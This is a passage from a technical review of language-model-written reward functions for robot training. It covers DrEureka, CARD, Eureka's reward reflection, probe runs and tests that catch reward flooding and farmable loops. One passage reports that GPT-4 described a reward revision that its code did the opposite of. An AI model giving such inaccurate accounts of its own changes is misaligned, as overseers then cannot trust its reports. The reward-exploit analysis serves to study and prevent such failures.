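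Human designers also use privileged state. *RARM* (2026) describes this as a normal part of reward engineering for robots that train in simulation. For example, if the task is to turn an object, the object's orientation is the obvious thing to reward.

### When the policy can infer the quantity

A robot doesn't run its reward function after training. The reward can therefore use state that only the simulator knows, as long as the policy's observations contain enough information for the policy to earn the reward. For DrEureka, Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write a reward for making a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, run at 2 m/s. The reward code reads the torso's true velocity and height. The policy instead observes joint positions, joint velocities, a gravity vector showing the body's tilt, and a history of past observations and actions.

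Those readings are enough to estimate speed. While a foot stays planted, the body moves forward as fast as the foot moves backwards relative to the body, so a 0.3 m leg swinging at 5 radians per second moves the body at about 1.5 m/s. The angles of the planted leg also give the torso's height. Both estimates get worse when the foot slips, though the history helps the policy correct them.

Direction is harder to infer. The reward uses velocity along a fixed axis of the simulated world, and gravity gives no information about compass direction. If the robot veers 60 degrees off that axis, running at 2 m/s moves it along the axis at only 1 m/s, and the velocity factor in the reward drops from 1 to 0.37. The policy still learns from the reward to run straight from the start, but it has little information for correcting its heading. For another task in the same paper, balancing on a yoga ball,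 the policy also had a heading sensor.

A policy can sometimes manage with very little information. In DrEureka, GPT-4's reward for a robot hand that turns a cube uses the cube's position, velocity and rotation, while the policy observes only the hand's 16 joint angles and their history. The policy can probably infer something about the cube from these, because a finger that presses on it stops short of its commanded angle. The best DrEureka configuration turned a real cube by 9.39 radians in 20 seconds, about one and a half turns, compared with 3.24 radians for the human-designed one. On average, the 16 DrEureka configurations turned the cube by 4.67 radians and held it for 16.3 seconds, while the human-designed policy never dropped it.

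### When the policy cannot know what earns reward

Suppose an arm has to touch a target that is 20 cm to the left or right of centre, with equal probability. The reward function has access to the target's side, but the policy observes only the arm's joint angles, so the arm has to behave the same way in both cases. The table gives the average reward per step for two resting positions, with the distance d in metres.

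| Reward | Rest on one side | Rest in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| exp(−10d) | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| −d | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| −d² | −0.08 | −0.04 |

With the exponential reward, the arm learns to pick a side and reaches the target half the time, while with the squared distance it learns to stop in the middle, where it never touches the target. A different reward function can change which of these the arm learns, but none can make an arm that stops in one place reach the target more than half the time.

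This looks like a badly written reward in the training log, so a language model may revise the code for several rounds when the policy needs another sensor. If the arm could detect the target by touch, it could try the left side and then the right, and the policy could learn the task with a suitable reward.

### When training continues on the robot

A reward that uses `obj_base_pos` can't be computed on a real robot unless something measures the object's position. This doesn't matter if all the training happens in simulation. If the robot keeps learning after deployment, someone has to supply the position or find a way to train without it.

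*Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals* (2025) describes a method that needs rewards only in simulation. A small wheeled robot learned to follow a lane in simulation, where the training data included rewards. The data from the real track had no rewards, and the method used that data only to correct its model of how the robot moves. To measure the equivalent of the simulation reward during the final tests, the researchers had to record the robot's location with a motion tracker.

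Extra sensors can also provide the missing state. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) used an external camera and a printed marker on a cube to give a real robot arm the cube's position. A language model did not write the rewards in that paper, but the same equipment would work for rewards that one did write.

Estimated positions contain errors, and reward code written for exact values can magnify them. DrEureka's cube reward subtracts three times the cube's speed in m/s. If a camera takes 20 readings a second and the measured position jumps by 5 mm between readings, a motionless cube appears to move at 0.1 m/s, which lowers the reward by 0.3 per step. That is more than the 0.25 the hand receives for turning the cube at its target speed. An error that was the same in every position would do little harm, but the fingers block the camera's view more in some positions than in others, so the hand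 could learn to hold the cube where the view is clearest.

RARM computes the reward by comparing camera images with a single demonstration of the task, so it doesn't need the object's exact position.

A reward function that runs on real data may still be uninformative. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) used generated reward functions to score recordings of a real robot that people operated by remote control. It measured how often a successful attempt received a higher average reward than a failed one, where guessing would give 50%. Functions that a language model wrote without guidance averaged 53.9%, and those written with guidance from the paper's causal model averaged 96.5%. No robot was trained on the functions, so this tests only how they rank recordings.

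### Movements that work only in simulation

A simulated motor can usually run at full power indefinitely without overheating, and a simulated leg can scrape along the ground without wearing out. A reward function may therefore favour a movement that would fail on the real machine or damage it. This can happen even if the robot can measure every quantity in the reward code.

Automated search makes this more likely. As Ma and colleagues point out, over-exerting the motors or moving unnaturally can often raise a policy's simulated score, so a search that selects by score favours reward functions without a penalty on motor torque.

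### DrEureka's safety instruction

DrEureka's prompt to GPT-4 includes a safety instruction. For the Go1, it specifies that the policy will run on a real robot and should be steady, with little change from one action to the next. It also specifies a torso height of about 0.34 m, a level body, smooth leg movements and joints that stay within their limits.

Ma and colleagues tested the instruction by running the same search without it. They trained the final policies in simulation without varying the physics, then ran them on the robot.

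| Prompt | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| With safety instruction | 1.70 ± 0.11 | 1.21 ± 0.39 |
| Without safety instruction | 1.83 ± 0.05 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

The robot trained without the instruction ran faster in simulation, but it dragged its hip and three of its feet on the ground. On the real track it fell on its face at the starting line. This policy would still have scored higher on the task metric, which gives exp(−(v − 2)² / 0.25) per step at speed v. That is 0.89 at its speed of 1.83 m/s, compared with 0.70 at the 1.70 m/s of the robot trained with the instruction.

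The two reward functions explain much of the difference. Without the instruction, GPT-4 rewarded speed and subtracted penalties for abrupt changes in the motor commands and for rotation of the body. With the instruction, it multiplied five factors, for speed, height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness. Suppose dragging lowers the torso to 0.20 m and the robot meets all the other requirements. Leaving out the first function's penalties, the rewards per step are:

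| Behaviour | Reward without instruction | Reward with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Upright at 1.70 m/s | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Dragging at 1.83 m/s | 0.99 | 0.42 |

If a joint went beyond its limit, the second reward would fall to zero, however fast the robot ran. Torso height, which discourages dragging, is also a privileged variable, so banning all privileged variables would remove one of the best safeguards here.

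The ablation is good evidence that a policy can score well in simulation and still be useless. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 writes safe rewards when asked, because the instruction included an expert's description of how the robot should run, down to the height of its torso. A bare request for safety might have done much less. The function written without the instruction already penalised abrupt commands, so its important omission was probably posture. Each row also comes from a single final reward function, trained with three random seeds.

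The instruction for the yoga-ball task warned that fast or jittery actions might burn out the motors, and recommended a weight of about 0.00001 for any torque term because the raw torques are large. GPT-4's final reward left torque out and penalised large and abrupt actions instead.

### Varying the simulated physics

Even with the safety instruction, the robot ran 29% slower on the real track than in simulation. DrEureka reduces this gap with domain randomisation, which varies properties such as friction, mass and motor strength during training so that the policy can't rely on one set of values.

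DrEureka first runs an early policy in simulation, changing one property at a time, to find the range over which the policy still works. GPT-4 then picks which properties to vary and narrows their ranges. Policies trained with the same reward function on 16 of these choices averaged 1.66 m/s on the robot, compared with 1.32 m/s for the human-designed reward and ranges. When GPT-4 chose without the measured ranges, the average was below 0.1 m/s, and 15 of the 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously.

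The best of the 16 policies reached 1.83 m/s, but Ma and colleagues could identify it only by testing all of them on the robot. Each policy had trained under different physics, so their simulation scores weren't comparable.

### Training a second policy on sensor data

If the reward has to use privileged state, the usual remedy is to train two policies. A teacher policy learns in simulation with access to that state. A student policy then learns to copy the teacher's actions from sensor data alone, and only the student runs on the robot. DrEureka trained the Go1 this way.

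Text2Touch does the same. Its teacher observes the object's position and velocity, while its student has only joint readings and touch. Field and colleagues tested four students on a real hand, three trained from generated rewards and one from a human-written reward. The table compares each teacher's result in simulation with its student's result on the hand. The time is how long the student kept going before the trial ended, up to 30 seconds.

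| Reward written by | Teacher's rotations in simulation | Student's rotations on the hand | Student's time on the hand (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.92 | 0.99 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5.46 | 1.18 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5.48 | 1.28 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.26 | 1.37 | 25.1 |

All three generated rewards did better than the human-written one, but DeepSeek-R1's was the worst of the three in simulation and the best on the hand. Simulation was also a poor guide to stability, since the human-written reward gave the longest episodes in simulation but the shortest on the hand. Field and colleagues suggest that simulated contacts are too rigid and make fast movements look riskier than they are. If so, unrealistic physics can also make a movement that works well on the real robot do worse in simulation.

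A student can't copy a decision that depends on information it lacks. In the example with the hidden target, the teacher sees the target and moves straight to it, going left in half of the recordings and right in the other half. The student gets the same observation whichever side the target is on. Text2Touch trains its student to minimise the average squared difference from the teacher's action. In this example, that would teach the student to stay in the middle, even if the teacher's reward favoured picking a side.

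The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes another option, which is to give the privileged state only to the critic, a part of the learning algorithm that the robot doesn't need after training. The critic estimates future reward. Better estimates can speed up learning, but the policy still gets no information about which side the target is on.

### Choosing which variables the model sees

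A designer can also restrict the prompt to variables that the robot can measure. This makes sense if training will continue on hardware, because the reward function will have all its inputs there. For training in simulation, the restriction can remove variables that the reward needs. GPT-4 could hardly have written a reward for turning the cube if it had seen only the 16 joint angles of the hand.

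Heng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution*, automated the choice of variables for a different purpose. The reward observation space is the set of variables a reward function uses and the operations it performs on them. Their system keeps a table of how often earlier reward functions used each variable and how successful those functions were. If a function with four variables leads to 80% success, each variable gets a credit of 0.2. The system prompts GPT-4 to favor variables with high credit and little past use. It alternates between rounds of choosing new variables and rounds of combining the same variables in new ways, but if success is too low, it keeps looking for new variables.

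On 20 simulated tasks for two robot hands, this method did better than Eureka on 9, about as well on 5 and slightly worse on 6. But the table doesn't record whether a robot can measure a variable. An exact object position that helps in simulation gets as much credit as a joint angle, so the search could easily lead the model towards privileged state. It would be simple to add a column for the sensor that supplies each variable. The model could then keep useful privileged terms, but avoid them where the hardware needs to compute the reward.

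### Results on real robots

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), who are not the group behind Auto MC-Reward, report a broader hardware test in *HARBOR*. Their system uses language-model agents to set up a simulated task, write its reward and train the policy. The researchers built four tasks in each of four simulators and ran every resulting policy ten times on a real robot. Each table cell gives the success rate in simulation, then on the robot.

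| Task | IsaacLab | ManiSkill | Genesis | MJLab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack cubes | 89% / 50% | 94% / 60% | 94% / 60% | 22% / 10% |
| Insert into drawer | 94% / 60% | 65% / 40% | 78% / 40% | 12% / 0% |
| Lift box | 100% / 80% | 100% / 80% | 94% / 80% | 100% / 20% |
| Grasp with robot hand | 97% / 90% | 93% / 70% | 97% / 70% | 0% / 0% |

In the box-lifting task, policies from IsaacLab, ManiSkill and MJLab all succeeded every time in simulation. On the robot, the first two each succeeded in eight of ten trials, and the MJLab policy succeeded in only two. Ten trials is a small sample, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance alone. Li and colleagues attribute MJLab's poor simulation results mainly to its physics, because the agents struggled to find settings that kept the robot stable. The same problem may explain the MJLab policy's low success rate on the real robot, but the reward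 functions also differed between simulators and could have contributed.

People supplied recordings of the real robot, which HARBOR used to adjust the simulated physics, and gave feedback on how much to vary the physics. Deployment still required manual engineering.

Sadikoglu and colleagues tested a narrower skill with ROOT, their system for finding rewards that produce a requested style of movement. They used a generated reward to train a trot in simulation, then ran it on a real Go2 for seven or eight trials. The robot kept the alternating diagonal steps that define a trot. Its steps were more regular than those of the manufacturer's controller or a policy trained on a hand-written reward, although the manufacturer's controller came closer to moving both legs of each diagonal pair together. The comparison measured gait quality and included no other generated reward on hardware, so it doesn't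 show whether ROOT's way of finding rewards improves transfer.

Some recent work has been tested only in simulation. *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) has GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 propose the form of the requirements for a four-legged robot's gait, and sets the numbers in them from expert movements. It varies friction and motor properties in training but has not yet tested the results on a physical robot.

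*MimicAgent* (2026) avoids generated reward functions, which it calls brittle, particularly for unusual robots such as four-legged ones with wheels. Instead, the language model writes rough example movements for the policy to follow. Policies trained on these examples worked on real robots.

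## Checking the code before training on it

Training one policy with CARD took between half an hour and about four hours, depending on the task, and according to Ma and colleagues, a full-strength Gran Turismo agent takes about ten days to train. Reading a reward function or running it on a few inputs takes seconds. A sandbox test already catches crashes before training starts. Other checks look for faults in code that runs without crashing. In order of increasing effort, they need the text of the code, some invented inputs, recordings of past behaviour, or a little training.

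### Review by a second model

Auto MC-Reward, the Minecraft system that Li and colleagues built in 2023, has a reward critic review each function before an agent trains on it. (ERFSL's critic reads a term only after a training run has failed.) GPT-4 first writes the function, with its reasoning in comments at the top. GPT-4 then reviews the code under a different prompt, which raises three questions:

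- Does the code do what the comments describe?
- Does it follow the design rules, such as the required format?
- Does it take account of the game information, such as the names of blocks?

The critic accepts the reward function or rejects it with a critique for the next draft. The critic reviews up to three drafts. In the published pseudocode, if the third draft is also rejected, GPT-4 rewrites the function once more, and that version is used for training without a review.

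Li and colleagues measured the critic's effect on the search for diamonds, with and without a separate model that analyses failed episodes.

| Setup | Success without critic | Success with critic |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis of failures | 35.1% | 40.5% |
| With analysis of failures | 43.1% | 45.2% |

The table in the paper has no error bars, so the gain of 2.1 points could be chance. The first row is more interesting because the agents started from a policy that had learned by imitation and already succeeded 38.9% of the time. Training on unreviewed rewards seems to have made that policy slightly worse, and training on reviewed ones slightly better.

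The critic should be able to catch a penalty that looks for "magma", because its prompt lists "lava" among the block names. It is unlikely to catch a reward for the wrong behaviour, since its prompt includes an instruction not to check whether the function meets the task description. Code that matches its own comments can therefore pass even if the comments describe a bad idea. In one example, a function that had been through this process rewarded movement, and the agent collected the reward by moving back and forth.

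### Tests on invented inputs

A few small tests can expose faults that a reviewer might miss. Suppose a model writes this reward for a wheeled robot that should drive gently to a charging dock. Distances are in metres, γ is 0.99, and docking ends the episode.

```python
def compute_reward(prev_d, d, speed, docked):
    terms = {
        "progress": 2.0 * np.maximum(prev_d - d, 0.0),
        "near": -np.log(d),
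        "speed": -0.2 * np.exp(-speed),    # penalise high speed
        "docked": 10.0 * docked,
    }
    return sum(terms.values()), terms
```

The function runs without error on ordinary inputs, but it fails all four of these tests:

| Test | Input | Result | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite output at extremes | d = 0 | `near` is infinite | Term without a limit |
| Right direction | Speed rises from 0.5 to 2 | `speed` rises from −0.12 to −0.03 | Reversed penalty |
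| Nothing for standing still | Parked at 0.5 m for 100 steps | `near` earns about 44 | Reward flooding |
| Nothing for a closed loop | From 1 m out to 2 m and back | `progress` earns 2 per lap | Farmable term |

The tests check each term separately because one term's loss can hide another's gain. The results also depend on the inputs chosen. If the robot were parked at 2 m instead of 0.5 m, it would get −0.69 a step from `near`, and the standing-still test would pass.

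A direction test needs more than two values. The penalty for fast spinning printed in Eureka is zero at a speed of 0.5 and 0.016 at a speed of 1, so a test at those two speeds would find nothing wrong. Trying ten speeds in between would show that the penalty peaks just above 0.5 and then falls. A related test changes an input in a way that shouldn't affect the reward. For example, reversing the signs of all four numbers in an orientation would have exposed the fault in Eureka's rotation term.

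The standing-still test can reject a sound reward function if it requires the reward to be exactly zero. Shaping with a negative potential, for instance, gives a small positive reward for each step of waiting without making waiting worthwhile. It is safer to compare the discounted return from waiting with the return from finishing the task. In some tasks, such as balancing a pole, the reward may need to favour staying still, so whoever writes the test has to know the task.

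Closed loops are the hardest case to check because there are so many to try. The diamond-finding reward that Li and colleagues print gives 0.1 for a step that brings the agent closer to a visible diamond and −0.1 for a step away from it. The function passes the obvious test, because a step forward followed by a step back earns nothing overall. But the penalty applies only while the diamond is in view, so an agent can collect reward repeatedly by walking towards the diamond, turning round, walking back with it out of sight, and turning round again.

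In Auto MC-Reward's version of the game, a step covers 0.2 m and a turn covers 15 degrees. Suppose an agent starts 8 m from the diamond in a clear tunnel, walks 4 m forward, turns around, walks back and turns around again. Each lap takes 64 steps and earns 2 points. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, repeating the lap indefinitely is worth about 3.8, while walking straight to the diamond is worth about 3.4. The paper doesn't report that any agent learned this loop. Its training method also penalises large departures from the initial policy, which makes an agent less likely to discover the loop.

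All four tests assume that the inputs are correct. If `d` measured the distance from the wrong end of the robot, every result would be the same. A language model could write both the reward and the tests, but it might misread the task in the same way each time.

Most published systems test much less than this. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) describes unit tests that check whether the code runs and returns output of the right shape and type. The Gran Turismo system calls each function on randomly sampled states and actions. Neither test would reliably catch even the infinite value at the dock, since a random distance is almost never exactly zero.

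Formal verification would remove the problem of choosing inputs. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) explains that a proof covers all possible inputs, while a test suite covers only some of them. That paper is about programs in general, but reward functions should be good candidates because they are often short pieces of arithmetic. It would be easy to try to prove that a corrected `speed` term never rises with speed. Proving that no loop earns a reward would be much harder, because it also requires a formal model of how the robot can move. In both cases someone still has to state the right property.

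### Ranking recorded episodes

Recordings of real attempts avoid the need to invent inputs. CARD uses them in a check called trajectory preference evaluation, where a trajectory is the record of one episode. The idea is that a good reward function should score successful episodes above failed ones. Sun and colleagues apply it in five steps:

1. GPT-4 writes a first draft, and an agent trains on it. There are no recordings yet, so this draft can't be tested.
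2. The system records 100 episodes from the trained policy and labels each one a success or a failure.
3. GPT-4 revises the function. The system runs the new code on the old recordings and works out the average reward per step for each episode.
4. It compares the averages. Under the strict definition, the worst success must score above the best failure. In practice, CARD accepts a function if its ranking accuracy exceeds 80%.
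5. If the function passes, an agent trains on it. If not, GPT-4 receives the accuracy and two example episodes, and rewrites the code without any training.

Scoring 100 episodes of 200 steps takes 20,000 calls to the reward function, while a training run takes one or two million simulated steps. But CARD normally revises the function only twice. According to the paper, the test decides whether to train on the first revision, and the second becomes the final function without being tested. The test can therefore save at most one intermediate training run per task, and Sun and colleagues don't report how often it did.

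Their printed example, in which a robot has to lift a cube, shows how much the check depends on its labels. The first draft taught the robot to grasp the cube without lifting it. GPT-4 revised the function twice, and both revisions failed the test. These are the scores for the two example episodes:

| | First revision | Second revision |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on lifting | 2 | 10 |
| Weights on distance and action size | −2 and −0.1 | −1 and −0.05 |
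| "Successful" episode, 104 steps | −170.08 (−1.64 a step) | −85.04 (−0.82 a step) |
| Failed episode, 200 steps | −33.37 (−0.17 a step) | −15.37 (−0.08 a step) |

The second revision halved both penalties, multiplied the lifting weight by five and left the grasping weight at 0.5. The successful episode's score then fell to exactly half its previous value, to the last printed digit. This is possible only if the lifting and grasping terms were zero throughout, which means the code detected no grasp and no rise in the cube's height in an episode labelled as a successful lift. Either the label is wrong or the reward function read the wrong quantities. GPT-4 had responded to the first failure by increasing the reward for lifting, which could not have changed this episode's score.

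The rejected second revision has the same weights as the function the paper presents as CARD's result for this task after two rounds. Sun and colleagues report that CARD matched or beat the other automated methods on every task, including this one. The check may therefore have rejected a usable reward.

The check has nothing to compare if no recorded episode succeeds. This is most likely on a hard task with a poor first draft, when a check that takes little compute would be especially useful. In the cube example, GPT-4's summary of the training log gives a success rate of 0% throughout, and the paper doesn't explain where the successful episode came from.

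The recordings also come from policies trained on earlier rewards, so they may not contain the behaviour that a new reward encourages. Suppose a revision adds a bonus every time the gripper closes on the cube. A robot could collect the bonus repeatedly by grasping and releasing the cube. If the recorded robots either held the cube or dropped it once, the successful recordings may still rank first, and the function would then pass the check.

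Averaging reward per step can hide an exploit even when the recordings contain it. Sun and colleagues chose averages because a failed episode usually lasts longer than a successful one and can collect more reward as a result. But the agent maximises its return, so that extra reward is an incentive. Under the flooded DoorKey reward, an agent that finishes in 30 steps averages 0.045 a step, and one that walks in circles averages 0.016. This function would pass the check, but comparing discounted returns would have caught the reward flooding, because circling has the higher return at γ = 0.99.

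### Demonstrations and preferences

An expert demonstration can provide the missing example of success. *PROF* (Sun, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) ranks reward functions using one expert episode and a large set of unlabelled recordings, without training an agent. A good reward function should give the expert episode a return at least as high as that of any other recording, within a tolerance of 1%. It should also give the expert episode a higher return than 10,000 copies of it with random noise added to the observations and actions. The score is the average of the fraction of recordings and the fraction of noisy copies that the function ranks below the expert, so a function that achieves 90% and 70% scores 0.8.

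PROF then trains a policy on the recordings, using the highest-ranked function to fill in the rewards. Across nine sets of recordings of simulated running and hopping robots, these policies scored 724.8 in total, compared with 692.4 for policies trained by the same algorithm with the benchmark's own rewards. So the ranking can pick out useful functions.

Scoring reward functions by how well they rank the expert can also mislead the search. PROF keeps every candidate and picks the one with the highest score, so further rounds of revision can never lower that score. But the trained policy's performance peaked after one round on the running and hopping tasks and after two on mazes, then declined. In those later rounds, the chosen function ranked the expert at least as well as the earlier one but produced a worse policy. The paper suggests that limited information and reward hacking may be responsible.

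For Gran Turismo, Ma and colleagues replaced success labels with preferences. A vision-language model compares pairs of recorded races. The system scores each new reward function by subtracting its disagreements with the model's preferences from its agreements, then dividing by the number of pairs. A function that agrees on seven pairs out of ten scores 0.4. The system writes ten functions per round and trains agents only on the five highest-scoring ones.

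This filter probably contributed little. Its predictions of which agents would do better were well above chance only with about 100 preferences, but each search collected ten per round for at most four rounds, and none were available in the first round. With enough preferences, the test would take very little compute, but it scores average reward per step, so it could miss flooding for the same reason CARD's test could.

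### Short training runs from a shared checkpoint

Recordings can't show what an agent will learn from a new reward. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with probe runs. It copies a partly trained policy once for each candidate reward, trains each copy briefly on its reward, and scores all the copies on the same task metric. The copies start with the same policy, value estimates and optimiser state, so earlier training can't explain differences in their scores.

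Whether a reward function looks useful can depend on how competent the policy already is. Suppose one function gives a robot points for moving its hand towards a cabinet handle, and another gives points only for opening the door. An unskilled robot never touches the handle, so it learns nothing from the second function, which looks useless. Once the robot can grip the handle, the second function is the useful one, and the first may only reward the robot for keeping its hand there.

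Wu and colleagues repeated the probe runs and counted a verdict as reliable if the same reward won at least 75% of the time by a clear margin. On a cabinet-opening task with three candidates, two of which are called A and B here, the reliable winners were:

| Training before the test | 50-update probe | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | none | none | none | none |
| 1,000 | none | none | B | B |
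| 1,500 | A | A | none | B |
| 2,000 | none | none | none | none |

The first two rows fit the paper's claim that comparisons become informative once the policy is competent enough, but the other two complicate it. At 1,500, A reliably wins in the short probes and B reliably wins in the longest, so even a consistent result may hold only for one length of training. At 2,000, there is no reliable winner.

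RHyVE uses these verdicts to decide whether to train on one reward throughout or switch partway. For the cabinet task, Wu and colleagues compared training on the reward closest to the task with starting on an easier, dense reward and switching at 50. They averaged the results of each approach over eight runs.

| Training schedule | Best success score | Final success score |
|---|---|---|
| One reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
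| One reward, plus extra training equal to the cost of the probes | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Switch at 50 | 0.389 | 0.163 |

Extra training accounts for most of the gain in the best score, but not in the final score. The runs also varied greatly. The paper's test comparing best scores under the first and last schedules gives p = 0.305, which is no real evidence of a difference. Another table in the paper gives a best score of only 0.185 for what appears to be the same schedule.

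The results are also weak evidence that the probe runs are useful. The successful switch came at 50, but the earliest comparison came at 500 and was unreliable. If both numbers count the same units of training, as they seem to, the switch could not have been based on a reliable comparison. The researchers chose it because it did best on three development runs.

With rewards written by a language model, switching at 50 raised the best score from 0.211 to 0.639 for a lightly filtered set of candidates, but only from 0.145 to 0.207 for a more carefully curated set. Wu and colleagues conclude that no fixed schedule suits every set.

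Probe runs suit a short list of candidates better than a large batch like Eureka's 16. On the cabinet task, comparing three rewards took 29 minutes and always identified the best one. Comparing ten took 98 minutes and identified it half the time, although it was always among the top three. On a cube-stacking task, none of the training schedules achieved more than a negligible success score, so the researchers could not rank them.

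## Reward reflection: feeding training statistics back to the model

A score for the trained policy doesn't show what is wrong with the reward. If a robot opens a door 20% of the time, the cause could be a weak bonus for reaching the handle, an oversized effort penalty, or a term that the robot can keep collecting without opening the door. Reward reflection gives the language model a text summary of how each reward term and the task metric changed during training. How well a reward works also depends on the learning algorithm, so Ma and colleagues designed Eureka's summary to show what the algorithm did with each term.

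### How Eureka builds the summary

Eureka records the value of each reward term, the task metric and the episode length at ten evenly spaced points during training. Afterwards it prints each quantity as a list of ten numbers, followed by the maximum, mean and minimum. The table shows part of one summary, for a humanoid learning to run.

| Quantity | 1st snapshot | 4th | 7th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
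| Velocity term | 1.05 | 66.72 | 148.37 | 204.21 |
| Posture term | 3.26 | 3.27 | 3.28 | 3.27 |
| Task metric (forward speed) | −0.05 | 2.95 | 3.52 | 3.67 |
| Episode length | 31.94 | 123.72 | 135.18 | 136.41 |

Below the numbers, the prompt gives three rules for interpreting them:

1. If the success rate is always near zero, rewrite the whole function.
2. If a term's values hardly change during training, the algorithm can't optimise the term as written. Change its scale or temperature, rewrite it or discard it.
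3. If a term is much larger than the others, rescale it.

In this example the velocity term was exp(speed) and the posture term was exp(torso height). GPT-4 applied the second rule and concluded that the posture term had little effect because its values were nearly constant. It divided the speed by 5 and the height by 10 inside the exponentials, and added a penalty for energy use. The task metric's best value rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

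The revision reduced a real imbalance. Speeding up from 4 to 5 m/s added about 300 times as much reward as raising the torso from 1.1 to 1.2 m under the old function, and about 44 times as much under the new one. But GPT-4's diagnosis that the algorithm had failed to optimise the posture term was doubtful. A posture term of 3.27 corresponds to a torso height of about 1.18 m, and the humanoid was already at that height in the first snapshot. The term probably stayed flat because the humanoid was upright for most of each episode.

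### What a flat term means

The appendix to the Eureka paper contains two more summaries with a flat term, and the explanation seems to be different each time.

| Task | Flat term | Range | Task metric | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid running | Posture | 3.25 to 3.31 | Rose from about 0 to 3.67 | Already upright at the start |
| Hand turning an object | Rotation | 0.30 to 0.34 after the first snapshot | Rose from 0.83 to 8.83 over the same period | A new target appears after every success |
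| Two hands passing an object | Angle from the target | 2.19 to 2.22 | Never above 0.33 | The hands never learned to control the angle |

For the hand turning an object, GPT-4 ignored the second rule and kept the term, which was sensible because the number of successes had risen tenfold. The rule's diagnosis fits only the two hands passing an object. There GPT-4 announced that it would make the rotation term more sensitive and leave the distance term alone, but the code did neither. With d for the distance to the goal in metres and θ for the angle in radians, the two functions are:

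old reward = exp(−10·d − 0.2·θ)

new reward = exp(−12.5·d − 0.1·θ)

The revision halved the influence of rotation and increased that of distance. The success rate still rose from 33% to 64%, perhaps because the task metric counts any object within 3 cm of its goal and ignores rotation. GPT-4 may have improved the function by doing the opposite of what it had announced, so its explanation does not reliably describe what a revision changed.

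GPT-4 didn't always follow the first rule either. When the two hands had almost no success pouring from a kettle, it kept the structure of the human-written function. It raised the weight on the term for bringing the spout to the bucket from 1 to 5, and cut the terms for the hands' distance from the handles to less than a third of their former size. This revision raised success from 11% to 91%, so a success rate near zero doesn't always call for a new function.

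The summary can also leave out the terms' weights and signs. In one of Eureka's printed functions, the dictionary stores each term's value before the code multiplies it by its weight or subtracts it. A term logged at 10 with a weight of 0.01 contributes only 0.1, and a penalty appears as a positive number whether the code adds or subtracts it. GPT-4 also receives the code, so it can work out the contributions, but the third rule directs its attention to the raw sizes.

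Apart from *A Bird's-Eye View*, many papers compare their methods with their own versions of Eureka, which can differ from the original. *RDA* (2026), which replaces the numbers with an analysis of images, compares its method with a version of Eureka that uses only the mean, minimum and maximum of each term for reflection. This shorter summary loses more information, so a term that rises steadily from 0 to 1 looks identical to one that falls steadily from 1 to 0.

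### How much the statistics help

Ma and colleagues tested the effect of reward reflection by reducing the feedback to snapshots of the task metric alone. This lowered the average normalised score by 28.6% across the nine Isaac tasks, which range from balancing a pole to turning an object in a robot hand. The loss was greater on tasks with many state variables, where a single score gives the model less guidance about which part of the reward function to change.

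The normalised score is the improvement over the sparse reward divided by the human-written reward's improvement over it. One task can dominate an average of these scores. One Eureka reward function for opening a cabinet scored 11.98, while another for turning an object scored 1.45. Ma and colleagues limit scores to between 0 and 3 for their headline average, but they don't mention a limit for this ablation. The 28.6% figure is therefore stronger evidence that the statistics helped than of the size of the effect.

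Newer results are mixed. *MLREF* tested its system with the raw training feedback but without the step in which the model writes an analysis of it. Performance fell by an average of 53.3% on three tasks, the most consistent loss of any change in that experiment. The test also removed an analysis at the start of the search, so removing the later reflection may account for only part of the loss.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 design choices on nine tasks, and only four clearly helped. Adding numeric reflection or feedback on each reward term did not clearly help. Two of the four that did were summarising the feedback and giving the model a history of four turns. Eureka, by contrast, keeps only the latest function and its summary in the prompt, which Ma and colleagues had found to work well.

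The same paper also compared several rounds of feedback with none, by running Eureka on ten robot-arm tasks and splitting a fixed number of candidate functions into rounds in different ways. With 16 candidates, the split made little difference on seven tasks. On the other three, writing all 16 at once gave the worst result, so feedback seems to have helped there. With 80 candidates, a single round without feedback did about as well as Eureka's original five rounds of 16, with task success 0.01 higher.

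This is consistent with the older result that two rounds of 16 drafts beat 32 first drafts. The older experiments used GPT-4 on harder tasks, while the newer paper's main comparison used Claude Opus 5, which writes much better first drafts. If one draft in 80 is already good enough, selection will find it and feedback won't improve the result.

The revisions also did not bring the generated rewards closer to the benchmark's own. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured the distance between the two with a method that ignores differences due to potential-based shaping. Over five rounds on the robot-arm tasks, the distance fell significantly in 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in 10. The distance also barely predicted how well the trained policies did. Feedback can therefore improve a policy without correcting the reward the way a human designer would.

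### Probe runs and warning flags

Wang and colleagues feed back much less data but add a diagnosis. Their prompt contains no figures for separate terms, only the number of training episodes, the success rate and the mean reward. On the MiniGrid tasks the procedure has five steps:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes a reward function.
2. An agent trains on it for 500 episodes, which is the probe run.
3. If the agent succeeds at least 95% of the time, the revisions stop.
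4. Otherwise, a program checks the results for warning signs. Haiku receives the old code, the figures, any warnings and a fixed list of common faults, and writes a new version.
5. After at most three revisions, a new agent trains from scratch on the final function for 3,000 episodes.

The program can issue three warnings:

| Warning | Condition |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Mean reward above 0.5 and success rate below 0.2 |
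| Shaping too weak | Mean reward and success rate both below 0.1 |
| Learning plateau | Success rate between 0.1 and 0.7, with little improvement after more than 1,000 episodes |

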